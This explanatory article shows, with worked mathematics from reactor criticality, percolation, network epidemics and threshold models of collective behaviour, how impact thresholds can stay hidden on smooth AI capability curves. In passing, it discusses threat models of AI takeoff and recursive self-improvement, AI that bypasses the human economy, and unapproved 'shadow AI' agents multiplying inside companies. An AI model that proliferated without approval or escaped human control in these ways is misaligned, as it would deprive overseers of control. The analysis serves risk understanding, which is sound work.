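# Why impact thresholds can be invisible on smooth AI capability curves

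## How can steady growth end in a sudden change?

An impact threshold is a value of some growing quantity beyond which the quantity's consequences change in kind or start to grow much faster. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because the usual measures of AI progress rise fairly smoothly over time. These include benchmark scores, the number of working AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the share of firms using AI. A capability curve plots what AI systems can do against time, computing power or model generation. A smooth capability curve doesn't guarantee that the effects of AI will arrive smoothly, though they may.

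Climate scientists have long worked with a similar idea, which they call tipping points. The Environmental News Network article *Tipping Points In Earth System, Not Always Smooth* counts a large part of the Earth system as a "tipping element" if it meets two conditions. All the parameters that control it must combine into a single control, and that control must have a critical value at which a small push leads to a qualitative change in a crucial feature of the system.

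### Control and consequence

The control variable is the quantity that rises smoothly, and it is usually the one people plot. The consequence variable is the outcome they care about, such as the number of jobs that AI takes over or the share of a computer network that one fault reaches. Call the control variable x and the consequence variable y, and suppose that y depends on x through some function f, so that y = f(x). The speed at which y changes is then the slope of f multiplied by the speed at which x changes:

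dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt

A plot of x over time shows only the last term. Suppose x starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. If f is a straight line, y rises steadily too. If f is flat up to x = 50, nearly vertical between 50 and 51, and flat again after that, y stays constant for fifty years and makes its entire change in the fifty-first. The plot of x is the same straight line in both cases.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives an example of a steep function in its simulation of people who come to depend on AI and lose ability as a result. The simulation raised an index of AI capability from 0.50 to 0.99 in fifty steps, with fifty random runs at each step. Human capability fell fastest near 0.85, where the slope reached 12, so another 0.01 of AI capability reduced human capability by roughly 0.12. These numbers depend on assumed parameters, such as AI being able to do about 70% of cognitive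 tasks in professional work, and are not estimates for any real workplace. The more useful finding is that the threshold moved in a way nobody could have seen from the index alone. The averaged equations put it at an index of 1, but random fluctuations in the simulation tipped people into dependence earlier and lowered it to about 0.85.

y can also depend on x through people's expectations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that people who anticipate a technological breakthrough may redirect the development, deployment or regulation of AI well before it happens. The consequences then start before the control variable reaches the threshold.

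### A chain reaction

The best-known illustration in the AI debate comes from nuclear physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use it in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On a page titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they discuss a curve from METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. The curve has been roughly exponential for several years, and its gradual rise could seem reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nuclear fission also happens on a continuum.

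When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. DOE's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text from the US Department of Energy, defines the effective multiplication factor, k, as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the generation before. Below one, the reactor is subcritical and the neutron population shrinks. At exactly one it is critical and the population holds steady. Above one it is supercritical and the population grows. If k stays constant, a starting population N₀ becomes, after n generations,

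Nₙ = N₀ × kⁿ

Starting from a single neutron, the formula gives these averages:

| k | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |

After ten generations the three cases look much alike. After a thousand, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 500 million, although their values of k differ by only 0.02. The physics of each collision is the same in every row. Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below one to just above it, and the huge gap comes entirely from multiplying by k in every generation.

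Even a subcritical pile responds to some extent. One neutron and all its descendants add up to 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.90, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Anyone who measures that total can see it rise steeply as the pile approaches the threshold.

The physicist Enrico Fermi deliberately crossed this threshold in December 1942, with a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. According to Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi calculated that k would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile, so the critical layer was an ordinary layer like those before it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, recounts that Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, after announcing that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling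 off. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, so it doubled fourteen times and rose about 16,000-fold. Once k had passed the threshold, the consequence variable, radioactivity, kept growing without Fermi raising k any further.

That doubling time was long enough for a human operator to control the reaction only because some neutrons are released late. DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* (1993) puts the time between generations at about 0.00005 seconds for "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases directly, and about 12.5 seconds for "delayed" neutrons, which come from the decay of fission products. Delayed neutrons make up just 0.65% of the total for uranium-235, but they raise the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, or roughly a minute and a half using these typical figures. With prompt neutrons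 alone, it would take about 0.06 seconds. Once k is about 0.65% above one, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. A smooth increase in k therefore crosses a second threshold very soon after the first, and Fermi stopped between them because he knew where both were.

### Four routes to a threshold

Chain reactions are one source of steep functions. Four routes come up repeatedly in discussions of AI:

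- Many parts must all work. A long task fails if any step fails, so success on the whole task can stay rare while each step becomes slightly more reliable, and then become common within a short time.
- A rival falls behind. A technology that improves steadily may displace very little while the alternative is still better or cheaper, and a great deal soon after it draws level, as happened with horses and with human chess players.
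- Spread becomes self-sustaining. Each case of something (a fission, an infection, a fault in a piece of software) starts to cause more than one further case on average; AI systems that speed up AI research might form a loop of this kind.
- Adoption depends on earlier adoption. People or firms join once enough others have, so one extra adopter can be enough to set off a long run of them.

Self-sustaining spread and adoption that drives further adoption both involve feedback, but thresholds for completing long tasks or overtaking rivals don't need it. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) defines a tipping point as the place where change becomes self-perpetuating, so "impact threshold" is the broader term. Halting the control variable generally halts the consequences when there is no feedback, but with feedback they may continue for a long time, as they did in Chicago.

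Spread and adoption usually happen on networks, whose members are called nodes. A node can be a person, a firm or an AI agent, for instance. A link connects two nodes, such as a channel through which one agent reads another's output. A node's degree is its number of links. A cascade is a chain of adoptions or failures in which each one triggers others.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes, and k in the reactor is the same number for neutrons. Suppose a faulty agent can pass its fault to ten others. If each has a 9% chance of catching it, R is 0.9 and the fault dies out after about ten cases on average. At 11%, R is 1.1 and the fault can keep spreading. It may still die out by chance, since R is an average and the first faulty agent might infect nobody.

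*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that run inside companies without approval. In its model, the number of such agents grows exponentially once a growth factor, g, exceeds one. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from how the model is built, and that a real company would run into limits the model omits, including employees' attention, computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks. It also doesn't claim that any company is above the threshold today, since the parameters are unknown. A reproduction number above one means that growth can start, but it doesn't determine how far the growth goes.

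### Thresholds that people choose

In AI governance, "threshold" can also mean a policy threshold, which is a level that a company or government has chosen as the trigger for extra safeguards. For example, a developer might restrict access to any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous skills. A committee can move a policy threshold by voting, but to move an impact threshold it would have to change the system itself, which it might be able to do by, for example, cutting links in a network.

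Researchers who work on "planetary boundaries" try to establish how much human pressure the Earth's systems can absorb. P2P Foundation's *Planetary Boundaries* describes thresholds as intrinsic to the system and a boundary as a human judgment about how close to a threshold to go. Because the uncertainty is large, the researchers avoid attaching a single sharp boundary to a control variable. Similarly, an AI model that passes a policy threshold has not necessarily crossed an impact threshold, and staying below a policy threshold is safe only if the people who set it had a decent idea of where the danger starts.

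### What "invisible" means

A threshold can be invisible on a capability curve because it depends on a quantity that nobody has plotted, or because the plotted quantity passes the critical value without any bend, jump or other feature in the curve.

In a nuclear reactor, a small change in one quantity can make a chain reaction self-sustaining. This happens when the multiplication factor, k, reaches 1. The factor is the product of six numbers, one of which is the share of slowed-down neutrons absorbed by the fuel rather than by other materials in the reactor. In a worked example from DOE, this share is 0.751 and 10,000 neutrons become 10,065 in one generation, so k is about 1.006. If the share were 0.745 and the other five numbers stayed the same, k would be about 0.998. A chart of the fuel's share alone would show a small rise from 0.745 to 0.751, with no visible change at about 0.746, where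 the reaction begins to sustain itself. Marking that value on the chart wouldn't give a reliable warning for next time, because a change in any of the other five numbers would move the threshold.

A threshold that is invisible on one curve may still be detectable in another way. Fermi found the threshold in advance because he knew from theory that he should track k. Yudkowsky and Soares think no such theory exists for AI. Their evidence that intelligence has thresholds comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species' brains have similar gross anatomy and differ mainly in size, with ours three or four times larger. They argue that because nobody knows which change in the human brain made the difference, nobody can tell how close a current AI system is to a similar change. This is a reasonable argument for uncertainty, but it is weaker as evidence that AI has a threshold of the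 same kind. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that AI systems, which had some knowledge of language and science from the start, may not repeat the human pattern.

### Does gradual progress leave time to react?

Many people in the field presume that gradual progress gives society time to notice problems and respond. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* states that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. OpenAI bases a method on this idea in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says that in a "continuous" world, developers make the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from it. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book,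 Clara Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, humanity will have more than one chance to get safety right. She adds that AI progress has so far followed fairly predictable scaling laws.

Historical evidence supports expecting smooth curves. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports around five verified cases of sudden jumps in past technological progress, from an unfinished search, and describes such jumps as quite rare once a progress curve is under way. But the count excludes measures that go from zero to a positive number, and a consequence that is absent below its threshold would follow that pattern.

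Even when f is steep, slower growth in the control variable gives more time to respond. If the steep stretch covers a width w of the control variable, which moves at speed v, the transition lasts w/v, so halving the speed doubles the time available. Slowing down stops working when the consequences drive their own growth, because that growth doesn't depend on v. It also helps little if systems above the threshold behave so differently from those below it that experience with the earlier systems doesn't transfer.

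A better defence of gradualism is about f itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano the view that AI will speed up AI development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. This view predicts that the consequence variable will rise gradually, so the fact that smooth inputs can have abrupt effects does not refute it. The researcher Richard Ngo suggested a mechanism for this gradual rise in a 2021 written debate, where he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how common thresholds are. Ngo expected few of them in AI's impact, because at every stage people will do whatever AI can't yet do. If AI can do five of the hundred tasks that some industry needs, people do the other 95, and output rises a little each time AI takes on another.

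Yudkowsky accepted something like this for the economy before AGI, so he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. He and Ngo therefore agreed that people smooth the curve as long as they fill the gaps. Ngo's mechanism does not apply once AI systems no longer need people to fill those gaps, or in a network where agents pass faults to one another faster than anyone can step in.

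## When do added links join a network into one piece?

Percolation theory studies how separate pieces join up as connections accumulate. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the example of a porous stone under water. Each pair of neighbouring pores is connected with probability p, and water reaches the core only if connected pores form a path to it. When p is low, the connected pores form small pockets and the core stays dry. Above a critical value of p, called the percolation threshold, one connected group of pores runs through the whole stone. A forest fire spreads in a similar way, with tree density in place of p.

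### The random graph

The simplest network with a percolation threshold is the random graph, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. It has n nodes, and each pair is linked with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The average number of links per node, called the mean degree, is about c = np. A giant component is a connected group that contains a fixed share of the nodes however large the network grows. Newman, in *Random graphs as models of networks*, writes that a network linking people who have ever spoken to each other certainly has a giant component, while one linking only those who have spoken in the last 60 seconds presumably does not.

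Let S be the share of nodes in the giant component, and pick any node. Another given node connects it to the giant component with probability pS, which is the chance p of a link multiplied by the chance S that the other node belongs to the giant component. It therefore fails to do so with probability 1 − pS, or 1 − cS/n. Our node is outside the giant component only if all of the roughly n other nodes fail, which has probability (1 − cS/n)ⁿ. For large n this is e^(−cS). Since the chance of being outside is also 1 − S,

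S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. To see when there is another solution, plot both sides against S. The left side is a straight line with slope 1, while the right side starts with slope c and then bends downwards. If c is at most 1, they meet only at zero. If c is above 1, the curve starts out above the line and crosses it later, and the crossing point gives the size of the giant component. The threshold is therefore c = 1, when there are half as many links as nodes. For a million nodes, the equation gives:

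| Mean degree c | Number of links | Share S in the giant component | Mean group size for a random node outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 450,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 500,000 | 0 | no limit as n grows |
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 0.18 | 10.7 |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

If someone adds links at a steady rate, the number of links rises in a straight line, with no bend at 500,000. The ordinary average group size doesn't show the threshold either. Below the threshold, nearly every new link joins two separate groups and so reduces the number of groups by one. After 500,000 links, about 500,000 groups remain, with an average size of 2. The last column behaves very differently because it measures the size of the group that a randomly chosen node belongs to, which gives large groups more weight.

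### From links to cascades

The same mathematics describes anything that passes from node to node. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* showed that it applies to a large class of epidemic models. If a fault passes along each link with probability q, the crossing probability, we can decide before it starts which links it would cross by tossing a weighted coin for each link. We mark the links it would cross. The fault will eventually reach exactly the nodes connected to its starting point by marked links, so it can spread across a large network only if the marked links form a giant component.

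To find the threshold, consider a fault that has just arrived at a node of degree k. It came along one link, which leaves k − 1 ways out. However, the nodes that a fault arrives at are not typical. A node with twenty links sits at the end of ten times as many links as a node with two, so a fault is ten times as likely to arrive there. Weighting each node by its degree gives the mean excess degree, κ, where angle brackets mean an average over all nodes:

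κ = ⟨k(k − 1)⟩ / ⟨k⟩ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

The fault crosses each way out with probability q, so each case causes on average

R = qκ

new cases. Spread can sustain itself when R is above one, which means that q is above 1/κ. In the Erdős–Rényi graph κ is simply c, and if every link works (q = 1) the condition reduces to c > 1, as before.

Below the threshold, one case leads to R cases on average, then R², then R³, and so on. The mean cascade size is therefore the same sum as for a neutron and its descendants in a subcritical reactor:

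1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the mean from 2 cases to 10, and the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it to 100. Strictly, the formula applies to a node that received the fault through a link. If the fault starts at a randomly chosen node, the mean is 1 + q⟨k⟩/(1 − R), which is the same in an Erdős–Rényi graph.

Even above the threshold, many cascades stay small. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with R = 1.1, a fault at a random node has only about an 18% chance of starting a large cascade, which would reach about 18% of the network. The percentages match because both equal the share of nodes in the giant component of marked links.

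### Why the average degree misleads

Two hypothetical networks each have 1,000 AI agents and an average of four links per agent. In the even network, every agent has four links. In the uneven one, 900 agents have two links each and 100 hubs have 22 each.

| | Even network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree ⟨k⟩ | 4 | 4 |
| Mean squared degree ⟨k²⟩ | 16 | 52 |
| Mean excess degree κ | 3 | 12 |
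| Threshold for q | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| R when q = 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

A fault that crosses one link in ten dies out quickly in the even network but can keep spreading in the uneven one. The hubs make up a tenth of the agents but hold 2,200 of the 4,000 link ends, so a fault that crosses a link reaches a hub 55% of the time and can then spread along 21 other links. A network could therefore cross the threshold with no change in its number of agents or average degree if its existing links gradually shifted towards a few hubs.

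The error can be large in less extreme networks too. Newman compared his formula with a standard epidemic model that ignores the network and lets each case infect people at random. For one uneven degree pattern, the formula gave a threshold of q = 0.329, and simulations on networks of 100,000 nodes matched this. The standard model, with the same average number of infections per case, gave 0.558, so it would have wrongly classed q = 0.45 as safe.

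In some networks the number of nodes with degree k falls off so slowly, as a power of k, that ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, explains that the threshold then falls to zero, so any crossing probability above zero is enough. In a real network ⟨k²⟩ is finite, so the threshold is low but not zero.

### How sharp is the transition?

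In the Erdős–Rényi graph, the giant component starts from nothing and grows quickly but without a jump. Just above the threshold, S is roughly 2(c − 1), so increasing c from 1 to 1.01 brings about 2% of the nodes into the giant component. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition. Only the slope of S changes suddenly at the threshold, from 0 to 2.

A finite network blurs even the change of slope. In a random graph, the transition is spread over a range of c whose width scales as n^(−1/3), or roughly 0.1 for a thousand nodes and 0.01 for a million. At c = 1 the largest group has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, which is about a tenth of a thousand-node network and a hundredth of a million-node one. So for a company with a thousand agents, R = 0.97 and R = 1.03 would be hard to tell apart, and asking which day it crossed the threshold would make little sense.

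Some networks change far more abruptly. In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether a little choice over which links to add could shift the threshold. One way to choose, the "product rule", takes two random candidate links at each step, multiplies the sizes of the two groups each would join, and adds the link with the smaller product. If one candidate would join groups of 3 and 16 nodes (48) and the other would join two groups of 2 (4), the rule adds the second. *Explosive phenomena in complex networks* (D'Souza, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2019) reports that this delays the threshold from 0.5 links per node to about 0.888. Large groups then form very quickly.

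Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer (2009), in *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks*, conjectured that the transition was a true jump. Their simulations suggested that the largest group grows from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 within 2n^(2/3) added links. In a network of a million nodes, it would grow from at most 1,000 nodes to at least 500,000 within 20,000 links. Under ordinary random wiring, the largest group needs about 190,000 links beyond the threshold to reach 500,000 nodes. Friedman and Nishimura (2010), in *Explosive Percolation in Social and Physical Networks*, drew the "disconcerting implication" that giant clusters appear "(essentially) without warning".

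Riordan and Warnke (2011) disproved the conjecture in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*. They showed that no rule that picks among a fixed number of random nodes can produce a true jump in this setting. A jump would need a "powder keg", a stock of medium-sized groups that together hold a fixed share of the nodes and that relatively few links could fuse. For one to build up, groups of around a hundred nodes would have to hold a substantial share of the network at some point, then groups of around a thousand, and so on at every larger scale. At each scale, the time left before the threshold is comparable to the time such groups typically last before merging, so a fixed fraction of them would still be there at the threshold. Each scale would then hold some minimum share of the nodes, and with enough scales these shares would add up to more than the whole network.

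The proof is about the limit of infinitely large networks, though, and at any realistic size an observer would still see what looks like a jump. da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, had argued less rigorously that the transition is continuous under a closely related rule. Yet they calculated that in a network of 10¹⁸ nodes, a single link beyond the threshold would put about 10% of the nodes in the giant component. D'Souza and colleagues report that under the product rule, the largest change a single link can make in a network of n nodes shrinks only as n^(−0.065), so making the network a thousand times larger reduces it by about a third.

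D'Souza and colleagues attribute these explosive transitions to rules that hold back the growth of large groups while links continue to accumulate. A safety measure that only kept groups of agents from merging might similarly delay the threshold but leave less time to react once large groups form.

### Networks that depend on each other

A network can also break abruptly without a special rule for adding links, if it and another network depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled power stations controlled by computers that run on the stations' electricity. A node works only if it belongs to the giant component of its own network and its partner belongs to the giant component of the other. When some power stations fail, the computers they supply fail too. This cuts off more computers, whose power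 stations then fail, and the cascade continues. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, attribute Italy's nationwide blackout of September 2003 to this kind of dependence.

If both networks are random graphs with mean degree c, the solution of the model reduces to

S = (1 − e^(−cS))²

The only difference from the equation for a single network is the square, which is there because a node has to be connected in both networks. When S is small, the right side is about c²S², which is much smaller than S, so a small giant component can't exist. The first nonzero solution appears at c ≈ 2.46, where S is already 0.51, so the share of nodes in the joint giant component jumps from zero to about half as c passes that value.

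The same jump occurs in reverse when nodes fail. In a single random graph with a mean degree of 4, a giant component survives until random failures have removed 75% of the nodes. When two such networks depend on each other, the giant component collapses after about 39% have failed, and the share of nodes still working drops from 31% to almost zero. Hubs no longer help much, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

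Weaker coupling between the networks removes the jump. In simulations that Havlin and colleagues review, the break was abrupt when 80% of nodes depended on a partner in the other network and continuous when only 10% did. Giving some of the computers emergency power could weaken the coupling.

### Measurements that show the approach

Below the threshold, the largest group grows only with the logarithm of n and is a negligible share of a large network, but its growth can still be used to estimate where the threshold is. In *Micro-transition cascades to percolation*, Chen, Schröder and colleagues (2014) recorded the link density at which the largest group first reaches a given size. In a random graph, this size is proportional to one over the square of the distance to the threshold. When the size doubles, the remaining distance has shrunk by a factor of √2, so two readings are enough for an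 estimate. Using groups of roughly 128 and 256 nodes, Chen and colleagues estimated the threshold at 0.4996 links per node, compared with the true value of 0.5. But they had averaged over many simulated networks, 30,000 in one set of runs. A real network grows only once, and chance strongly affects when its largest group reaches any given size.

The size of the second-largest group helps confirm that a network has crossed the threshold. A random link joins two groups with a probability proportional to the product of their sizes, so once one group is well ahead, it tends to absorb the largest of the others first. The second-largest group therefore grows until about the threshold and shrinks afterwards, but nobody can recognise the peak until it has passed.

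The mean size of the groups outside the giant component gives the earliest and clearest signal, since it rises as 1/(1 − R) long before the threshold. If past faults have reached ten nodes on average, for example, R is probably around 0.9. But in the random-graph table, mean group size is nearly the same at c = 0.9 as at c = 1.1, so an observer also needs the size of the largest group to know which side of the threshold the network is on. The mean is also hard to measure close to the threshold, because a few very large cascades account for much of it. If the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of cascade size is three times the mean at R = 0.9 and ten times at R = 0.99.

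For interdependent networks, it may be better to measure how long cascades last. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the number of rounds of failure increases without limit as the system approaches collapse. Near the threshold, the share of the network still working can stay almost level for many rounds and then drop to zero, so a pause in the failures is not evidence that the cascade has ended.

### When the assumptions fail

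The formula R = qκ assumes that nodes are linked at random given their degrees, that the network has few short loops, and that each link transmits independently.

The formula overstates the danger in networks with many short loops, because a fault that goes round a loop comes back to nodes it has already reached. A square grid is an extreme case. Every node has four neighbours, so κ is 3 and the formula gives a threshold of q = 0.33, but Li and colleagues list the true value as 0.5. For a cubic grid, with six neighbours per node, the formula gives 0.2 and the true value is about 0.249. Social and technical networks also have many short loops. According to Newman's review of random graphs, two company directors who each sit on a board with the same third director also sit on a board with each other with probability 0.59, compared with 0.0019 in a random graph of the same size. Under Newman's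 approximate correction, if every node has four links and any two of its neighbours are linked with probability 0.2, each node has about 8.6 neighbours two steps away, rather than 12.

The formula can also understate the danger when links aren't random. Suppose the 100 hubs in the uneven network of 1,000 agents linked only to each other. Among the hubs, κ would be 21, and a fault could keep spreading once q passed 0.048, well below the 0.083 that the formula gives for the whole network. The fault could reach only the hubs, but those might be the agents that matter most.

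The links of a single node may not be independent either. Suppose operators catch some faulty agents within seconds and others only after days. An agent that runs for days will probably pass its fault along many of its links, and one that runs for seconds along none. Kenah and Robins, in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that with this kind of variation, Newman's method still gives the correct threshold, mean outbreak size below it and final size of a large epidemic, but the wrong probability of a large epidemic.

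The crossing probability may also depend on a node's degree. In his paper on epidemics, Newman considers nodes whose chance of infecting each neighbour is inversely proportional to their number of links, as might happen if an agent divided a fixed amount of activity among its contacts. A large epidemic is then impossible for any degree pattern, because extra links no longer add to the total spread.

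Many links work in only one direction, as when one agent reads another's output but not the reverse. For these links, κ becomes ⟨jk⟩/⟨k⟩, where j is the number of links into a node and k is the number out of it. This ratio is large when the agents that read from many others are also read by many others, and small when those are different agents. Newman noted that researchers rarely record both numbers for the same node, although the threshold depends on how the two are correlated.

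All these formulas also assume that a single contact can be enough to pass something on, so they don't cover a firm that adopts a technology only after several of its neighbours have.

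## When does one more adopter start a cascade?

A firm may ignore a new technology when one competitor uses it and take it up when five do. Its adoption threshold is the number or share of others who must adopt something before it will. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) set out the standard model of groups whose members behave this way. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting, new technology and walking out of a boring lecture as well. A person's threshold is the point where the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. For example, joining a riot becomes less risky as it grows, because each rioter is less likely to be arrested.

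### A crowd of 100

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 will riot even if no one else does, and breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

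More generally, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by round t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing at the first value of r where F(r) = r. On a graph, this is where the curve F first meets the diagonal. A slight change in F can lift the curve clear of the diagonal at that point, and the riot then grows until the next meeting point, which may be close to 100%.

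Granovetter found such a jump when he gave the crowd a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with a mean of 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six and then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, jumped to nearly 100. Solving his equation confirms these figures:

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Final share rioting |
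|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 4.0% |
| 12.2 | 5.5% |
| 12.3 | nearly 100% |

A wider spread puts more people at both extremes, and the extra people with low thresholds keep the riot growing past the point where it stalls with a narrower spread. The mean threshold is 25 in every row, so a survey of the crowd's average willingness to riot wouldn't detect the difference. Watching the early rounds of the riot wouldn't help much either, because at a standard deviation of 12.3, the equation gives only 7% participation after 20 rounds, with growth of less than 0.2 percentage points a round. Participation takes about 30 rounds to reach 10%, then only about six more to include everyone.

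Chance differences between crowds can also determine whether a riot spreads. Suppose that in a large city exactly 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds contain no instigator and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot if the whole city formed a single crowd.

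Some of this fragility comes from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated random crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time, every cascade reached everyone within about 25 rounds, because somebody who joins too early can fill a gap in the sequence of thresholds. The same randomness sometimes set off cascades in groups that otherwise had too few instigators to start one, which made the outcome in those groups harder to predict. At the critical point, the outcome stayed hard to predict in groups of ten, but not in groups of 100 or 1,000. One person's threshold is therefore unlikely to decide the outcome in a large population the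 way it did in Granovetter's first crowd, but the outcome can still change sharply when the mean or spread of people's thresholds crosses a critical value.

### Thresholds on a network

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone can see everyone else. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, used a random network where each node sees only its neighbours. A node adopts once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have adopted, and it never reverts. The rule uses a fraction because one adopter is a third of a node's neighbours if the node has three, but only a thirtieth if it has thirty.

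Suppose φ is 0.18 for every node. A node with five neighbours adopts as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20%, but a node with six neighbours needs two adopters, since one in six is only 17%. Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if a single adopting neighbour is enough to make it adopt, which happens when φ is at most 1/k for a node with k neighbours. He calls the other nodes "stable".

When a cascade starts from one node in a large, sparse network, hardly any node has two adopting neighbours at first. The cascade can therefore grow only through vulnerable nodes, and it can become large only if the vulnerable nodes form a giant component among themselves. Let pₖ be the share of nodes with degree k, and ρₖ the probability that such a node is vulnerable. Watts's cascade condition is then

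R = Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ / ⟨k⟩ > 1

where the sum runs over all degrees. Without ρₖ, the right-hand side would be the mean excess degree κ, so the formula is the familiar one for spreading faults with the stable nodes left out.

Leaving them out changes the effect of adding links. An extra link gives a node one more way to pass adoption on, but it also makes the node harder to tip, because each neighbour now counts for less. R therefore rises with the mean degree at first and then falls. For φ = 0.18 in an Erdős–Rényi graph, the formula gives:

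| Mean degree | Share of nodes that are vulnerable | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | almost 100% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.34 |

Large cascades are possible between mean degrees of about 1.02 and 5.8, which Watts calls the cascade window. In his simulations of networks with 1,000 nodes, the critical points were at 1.05 and 6.14, because the boundaries are less sharp in finite networks. At a mean degree of 6, almost half of the nodes are still vulnerable, but R is below one because a link is more likely to lead to a well-connected node, and those are stable.

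### The two edges of the window

Near the lower edge almost every node is vulnerable, so only the shortage of links limits a cascade. This is ordinary percolation. Cascades come in all sizes, and larger ones are progressively rarer.

Near the upper edge, most nodes have too many neighbours for a single adopter to tip them. Most shocks hit these stable nodes and die out almost immediately. But a sparse, connected group of vulnerable nodes still runs through the network, and occasionally a shock reaches it. All the vulnerable nodes in the group then adopt, which leaves many stable nodes with several adopting neighbours, so they adopt too. In Watts's simulations, the cascade then generally spread to the whole connected part of the network, even when vulnerable nodes were a small share of it.

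Watts ran 1,000 trials at a mean degree of 6.14 and saw one large cascade, which covered the entire network. The other trials produced only small cascades, which gave no sign that a large one was possible. If each shock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collapse, a system has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 shocks without one. A long record of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that such a system is safe.

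Removing links can also make such a network more prone to cascades. In the table, R rises from 0.34 to 1.33 when the mean degree falls from 8 to 5. Removing links always hinders a fault that needs only one contact to spread, so an operator who wanted to limit cascades by disconnecting agents would first need to know whether the agents respond to a single contact or to the share of their neighbours that have adopted.

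Hubs make it easier for a fault to spread link by link, but Watts found that networks with very uneven numbers of links per node were less vulnerable to random shocks, because a node with hundreds of neighbours is hard to tip. If a hub adopts first, though, its chance of triggering a large cascade is roughly proportional to its number of links near the edges of the window.

### When one contact is not enough

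Watts's cascades start among nodes that will adopt after just one neighbour does. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, examined what happens when there are no such nodes. They call a contagion complex if a person adopts only after contact with at least two different adopters, and simple if one is enough. Five conversations with the same colleague still count as one source. People might need more than one source because an unproven technology isn't credible until several colleagues use it, or because it becomes more useful as more people have it.

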